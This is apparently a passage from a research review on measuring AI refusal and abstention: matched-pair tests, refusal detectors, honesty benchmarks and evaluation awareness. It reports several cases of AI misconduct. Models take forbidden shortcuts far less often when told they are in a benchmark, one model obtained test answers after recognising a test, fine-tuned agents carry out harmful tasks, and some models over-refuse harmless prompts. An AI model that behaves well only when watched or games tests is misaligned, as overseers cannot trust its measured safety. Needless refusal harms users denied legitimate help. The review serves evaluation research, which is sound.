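The content of the training text mattered more. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an agent declining such temptations lowered the rate of harmful actions only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the agent's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of chats, in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, worked at least as well, even though the model took no actions in them. These tests measure an agent's harmful choices rather than its refusals of harmful requests, but they also show that training on text can change what a model does with tools.

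Fine-tuning for tool use can also weaken refusal. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained models on harmless web-browsing and coding tasks. After training, the share of harmful web tasks that Llama 3.1 8B refused fell from 31.7 to 7.9 per cent, and the share it completed rose from 23.8 to 61.9 per cent. Greater skill explains part of the rise in completions, because before training the model could complete only 2 per cent of the harmless tasks in a separate web test. Counting refusals is not enough, because Qwen2.5 7B refused more harmful web tasks after training (12.7 per cent, up from 3.2) but also completed more of them (57.1 per cent, up from 14.3).

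Hahm and colleagues also forced the trained Llama agents to begin every response with "I can't". The web agent then refused all its harmful tasks. The coding agent still carried out 48.1 per cent of its harmful tasks, compared with 63.4 per cent without the forced opening. Its success on harmless coding tasks fell further, from 84.3 to 46.8 per cent.

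## Tests that tell a learned marker from a working behaviour

A model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests may have learned to recognise harm, or it may refuse almost everything. To find out which, a tester has to vary the condition that should trigger the marker, in this case whether the request is harmful, and check whether the marker varies with it. The table gives five ways to do this and shows how a model could pass each test without having the working behaviour.

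| Test | Procedure | What a good result establishes | How a model could still pass without the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | Count the marker where its condition holds and where it does not | The marker carries information about the condition on these inputs | It reacts to some other feature that differs between the two sets |
| Matched pairs | Write two versions of each input that differ only in the condition | Topic, length and format do not explain the result | It reacts to the words that writers use to change the condition |
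| Transfer | Repeat the test on subjects and formats absent from training | The behaviour is not limited to the trained topics | It uses a cue that the new inputs share with the old ones |
| Intervention | Keep the question and change the evidence behind it, such as a document | The marker responds to the change | It reacts to a visible trace of the change |
| Action check | Record tool calls as well as text | The behaviour extends to what the model does | It seldom uses tools for any purpose |

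Khan and Bhuyan's planting test is an intervention on citations, and the tool-call studies applied the action check to refusals.

### Declining more without choosing better

Besides discrimination, which for abstention is the share of unknown questions declined minus the share of known ones declined, a test needs two figures:

coverage = questions answered ÷ all questions

error among answered questions = wrong answers ÷ questions answered

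Suppose a model knows the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly whenever it answers one of the other 300. The table compares four fine-tuned versions of it.

| Version | Declines: known / unknown | Discrimination | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, declines little | 10% / 10% | 0 | 90% | 270 | 30% |
| Random, declines a lot | 50% / 50% | 0 | 50% | 150 | 30% |
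| Selective, declines little | 10% / 40% | 0.30 | 81% | 180 | 22% |
| Selective, declines a lot | 50% / 80% | 0.30 | 41% | 60 | 15% |

Neither fewer wrong answers nor a lower error rate proves better discrimination. Declining more questions at random removes 120 wrong answers but leaves the error rate at 30 per cent. The two selective versions have the same discrimination, but the one that declines more has a lower error rate, with a third as many wrong answers and 280 fewer right answers.

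Comparing models at the same coverage avoids much of this problem. Wen and colleagues list several measures that do this for models that attach a confidence score to each answer. In one, the tester ranks the answers by confidence and finds the largest share the model could give while keeping, say, 95 per cent of them right.

Tests of refusal also need to measure how often a model refuses both harmful and harmless prompts. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 per cent on safety but complied with only 78 to 84 per cent of the harmless prompts. If every safe response was a refusal, their discrimination (the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones) was between 0.76 and 0.83.

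### Separating harm from a risky word

Suppose a model refuses every request that contains a risky word such as "bomb" and answers everything else. A tester gives it 100 harmful requests with such words and 100 harmless ones without them. The model gets all 200 right, so its discrimination is 1. The tester then adds harmful requests without risky words and harmless requests with them.

| Request | Contains a risky word | Contains no risky word |
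|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 refused (right) | 100 answered (wrong) |
| Harmless | 100 refused (wrong) | 100 answered (right) |

The model gets every added request wrong, so its score falls to 200 out of 400, or 50 per cent. It now refuses half of the harmful requests and half of the harmless ones, so its discrimination is 0. Adding only the harmless requests with risky words would have exposed half of the problem, with a score of 67 per cent and a discrimination of 0.5, because the test would still have contained no harmful requests in innocent language.

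Matched pairs build in this balance. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs in which the model should refuse one request and answer the other, and it reports the refusal rate separately for the 1,539 prompts on each side. A stricter score counts only the pairs in which the model gets both requests right. A model that refuses at random with probability *r* succeeds on a pair with probability

r × (1 − r)

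The same model gets at most 25 per cent of pairs right, although it gets half of the individual requests right. A model that reacts only to what the two requests in a pair have in common gets no pairs right.

Even when each harmful request is paired with a similar harmless one, the wording can reveal which is which. If the writers often make a request harmless by adding "in a video game", a model can learn to look for that phrase. A simple check is to train a classifier that only counts words. If it can tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones in new pairs, a model could do so without understanding them.

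### New subjects and near neighbours

A transfer test should include new inputs that call for the marker and similar ones that do not. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) built such a test from a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They made models decline questions about a harmless concept, such as rivers. A model that has learned the concept should also decline questions about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans. Choosing harmless concepts kept the models' earlier safety training from affecting the result.

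The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B declined each kind of question. Discrimination here compares the narrower concepts with the parent and neighbouring ones.

| Method | Target concept | Narrower concepts | Parents and neighbours | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with worked examples | 97.0% | 83.8% | 31.4% | 0.52 |
| Steering | 97.6% | 69.0% | 20.8% | 0.48 |
| SFT | 82.2% | 76.3% | 30.4% | 0.46 |
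| SFT, then training on preferences | 70.2% | 67.4% | 24.5% | 0.43 |

Abstention on the target concept varied by 27 points between methods, but discrimination varied by only 9, so a test limited to the target concept would have greatly exaggerated the differences. The transfer was also easier than it looks, because every method used some questions about narrower concepts as examples. On combined concepts, such as drinking alcohol in parks, models trained with SFT wrongly declined more than half of the questions about parent and neighbouring concepts.

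A model can also fail such a test because it lacks a fact. If it doesn't know that a name belongs to a river, it has no reason to decline. Vasisht and colleagues estimate that missing knowledge explains at most 35 per cent of the failures on narrower concepts.

### Detecting the marker

All these rates depend on deciding whether a response contains the marker. Phrase matching searches for wording such as "I cannot". It is fast and takes little compute, but it misses unusually worded refusals and counts a response that opens with a refusal as a refusal even if it then helps. A judge model reads the whole response, but it takes more compute and makes errors of its own.

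Vasisht and colleagues labelled 1,300 responses by hand and compared the methods on a subset of 934, half of which were abstentions.

| Method | Answers wrongly counted as abstentions (of 467) | Abstentions missed (of 467) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 61 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 55 | 5 |
| GPT-4o, with worked examples and reasoning | 37 | 24 |
| Phrase matching with an extra rule | 41 | 17 |

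The worked examples made GPT-4o less likely to mistake an answer for an abstention but more likely to miss a real abstention, and its total number of errors hardly changed. The extra rule counts a response as an answer if more than 100 words follow the refusal phrase and they include a turn such as "however, here is". This simple rule made the fewest errors overall, but Vasisht and colleagues designed it after examining responses from these models, and they warn that it may not work on other models.

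If a detector makes errors at the same rates whether or not the condition holds, then

measured discrimination = true discrimination × (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

For phrase matching, the factor is 1 − 0.13 − 0.02 = 0.85, so a true discrimination of 0.60 would be measured as 0.51. Error rates that differ between harmful and harmless requests are worse, because they can create apparent discrimination where none exists. For example, the phrase list includes the word "illegal", so a model that helps with a crime while noting that the act is illegal would count as refusing, and such remarks are rarer in answers to harmless requests.

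Newer studies still differ in what they count as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of a response with standard refusals and ignores what follows. *Safety for Whom?* counts a judge's output that the software cannot read as a non-refusal, which lowers the measured refusal rate on both sides. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a judge to sort responses into refusals, pivots to something else, requests for clarification and answers. On 100,000 prompts from real users, the Beam model refused 2.3 per cent and pivoted on 1.1 per cent, while GPT-OSS-120B refused 4.3 per cent and pivoted on 0.5 per cent. Counting pivots as refusals would narrow the gap between them from 2.0 points to 1.4.

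*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has a judge read the full record of each run for requests put directly to an agent. It first separates out technical errors and runs that the provider's own filter blocked, since neither is a decision by the model.

### Separating restraint, false assertion and confidence

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, introduced EHQ-3000, a test of what they call epistemic honesty. It has 750 questions of each of four kinds: questions about invented people and things, about events after the model's training, about real but obscure facts, and about a document from which the answer has been removed. Fixed rules classify each response as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong one. Three scores follow:

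restraint = (abstentions + hedged answers) ÷ all responses

avoidance of false assertion = 1 − (unqualified wrong answers ÷ all responses)

confidence match = 1 − calibration error on unqualified answers

These have weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 in the overall score. The table shows five of the 14 models, all of which answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Restraint | Avoidance of false assertion | Confidence match | Overall |
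|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

A single score would hide the difference between how often a model holds back and how well its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Claude 4.5 Haiku held back most often, but its confidence matched its accuracy much less closely than Claude 5 Sonnet's did. GPT-5.4-mini seldom held back, yet its confidence was the second best match of the 14 models.

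The first two scores give almost the same information, with a correlation of 0.99 across the models. They differ only by the share of right answers given without qualification, and the invented subjects and altered documents rule out such answers.

A model can also score well by declining nearly every question. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that declining every question earns perfect marks on the first two scores, though it leaves the third, and so the overall score, undefined. If a model answered one question and declined the other 2,999, the overall score would be defined, and it would be about 0.75 even if that one answer were wrong and fully confident, which is higher than ten of the 14 models scored.

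The researchers therefore restored the missing text in 259 of the documents and asked the same questions again. The models declined to answer 96.6 per cent of the questions when the answer was missing and answered 99.2 per cent correctly when it was present. They got both versions right in 95.8 per cent of pairs. This rules out indiscriminate abstention on these questions, but a surface cue could still explain the result. The altered documents had the word "REDACTED" in place of the answer, so a model that declined whenever it saw that word would pass. Deleting the whole sentence would be a better test. The other three kinds of question have no answerable counterparts, so restraint on them could be good judgement or a general reluctance to answer.

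The automatic classification, which uses fixed rules, is another weak point. Two people classified 560 responses without knowing which model had written each one. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with each other at 0.91, but the rules agreed with the final human labels at only 0.41. Merging the four labels into two, restraint and answer, raised the rules' agreement to 0.67. The rules understated restraint by 14 points on average, and by less for the Claude models than for the others. The four Claude models still took the top four places under the human labels, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

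### Working out what a model knows

To score abstention, a tester needs to know which questions the model could have answered, but an abstention leaves no answer to check. Some measures deal with this by letting the model's response help decide whether it should have abstained. One formula in the survey by Wen and colleagues is

recall = correct abstentions ÷ (correct abstentions + all wrong answers)

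An abstention counts as correct here only if people had labelled the question as one to decline. Declining an ordinary question therefore counts as a mistake, even though answering it wrongly counts as a missed abstention. Suppose a model declines exactly the 40 out of 100 ordinary questions that it would have got wrong. Those were the right questions to decline, but none of the abstentions counts as correct, and the model's rate of needless abstention is 40 per cent.

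Measuring the model's knowledge separately avoids this circularity but has other problems. The tester can ask each question many times and tell the model always to answer. Testing before fine-tuning misses whatever the fine-tuning changed, while testing afterwards works only if the model still tries, and a model trained to decline may guess carelessly when forced to answer. The model may also repeat the same wrong answer because of a misconception, so agreement between its answers doesn't prove that it knows the fact. If developers used that agreement to write the training labels, using it again in the test only checks whether the model learned the labels.

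Choosing questions that the model should be unable to answer is not always reliable either. In EHQ-3000, the models answered 23.6 per cent of the questions about obscure facts correctly and without hedging, so hedging or declining to answer those would have made the models less useful. Questions about invented subjects and recent events are safer, but they contain cues such as odd names or, as in Kazei's study, recent years.

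A cleaner design could use invented biographies like those of Dang and colleagues, who did not test abstention this way. A researcher could teach one copy of a model the birth years of half the people and the universities of the other half, then teach a second copy the reverse. Both copies would have seen every name, but only one would have been taught the answer to any given question. Both would then be trained to abstain in the same way and asked the same questions. If abstention depended only on wording, they would decline the same questions, and their average discrimination between taught and untaught facts would be zero. Facts taught this way, however, may not behave like those learned in ordinary pre-training.

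### A cue that works on every input tested

If a cue and the condition occur together on every input in a test, a model that follows the cue gives the same responses as one that follows the condition. The two can't be distinguished by scoring those responses differently or by adding more inputs of the same kind. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen inputs probably fails on at most about 1 per cent of similar inputs, at 95 per cent confidence, but it could still fail on every input where the cue or the condition is present without the other.

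A cue may be good enough if it works on every input the model meets in practice, but it can fail when the inputs change, and people trying to get past a model's refusals change them on purpose. The tester therefore has to guess what the cue might be and write inputs on which it fails. Directions in the model's activations can suggest possible cues, but a direction computed from the same inputs may reflect the same cue.

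### When the cue is the test itself

A model that recognises when it is being tested could refuse harmful requests in tests and comply with them in ordinary use. None of the five designs would reveal this, however carefully the tester matched the inputs, because every input would still be part of a test.

Current models can often recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. These results do not show whether a model would notice a test without being asked, or act on that knowledge. Models may, however, hold information about whether they are being tested even when nobody asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that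 probes on the internal activity of six models all separated test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7.

The evidence on behaviour is less settled. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts and sorted the responses by what the model wrote in its reasoning about being tested.

| What the reasoning mentioned | Refused |
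|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of the model's abilities | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 79.8% |

The difference is large, but a blatantly harmful prompt could make the model both suspect a safety test and refuse. Zhuang and Aranguri also chose the prompts that produced the most talk of testing. All of them were harmful, so the figures don't show whether the model got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or just refused more.

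A model's written statements about being tested may matter less than its internal recognition of a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) found that suppressing test recognition in QwQ-32B also reduced refusals, but that the written statements explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add a harmless feature to their code more often when a task looked like a test. After the researchers removed every detected mention of testing from the reasoning, the difference in how often the models added the feature to test and ordinary tasks was still 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 in another. A model's failure to mention testing is therefore weak evidence that it hasn't noticed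 a test.

A more direct experiment changes only what the model is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts a model to take a forbidden shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. The experiment covers only one task, and peralice calls the work tentative, but it is a clear sign that a recent model's good behaviour can depend on believing it is being tested.

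Developers' own assessments face the same difficulty. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 found that recognising a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the report barely estimates how much behaviour changes, or in which direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that an outside evaluator once declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Recognition can also spoil tests of ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test and obtained its answers.

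Evaluators can check whether a model is responding to the test format by running the same matched pairs twice, once in the usual format and once made to look like ordinary use. If the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in the second version, its behaviour depends partly on the format. Prompts from real users are harder to recognise as a test, but most are harmless, so they mainly measure false refusals. Someone still has to write the harmful prompts, and a model may recognise those as a test too.
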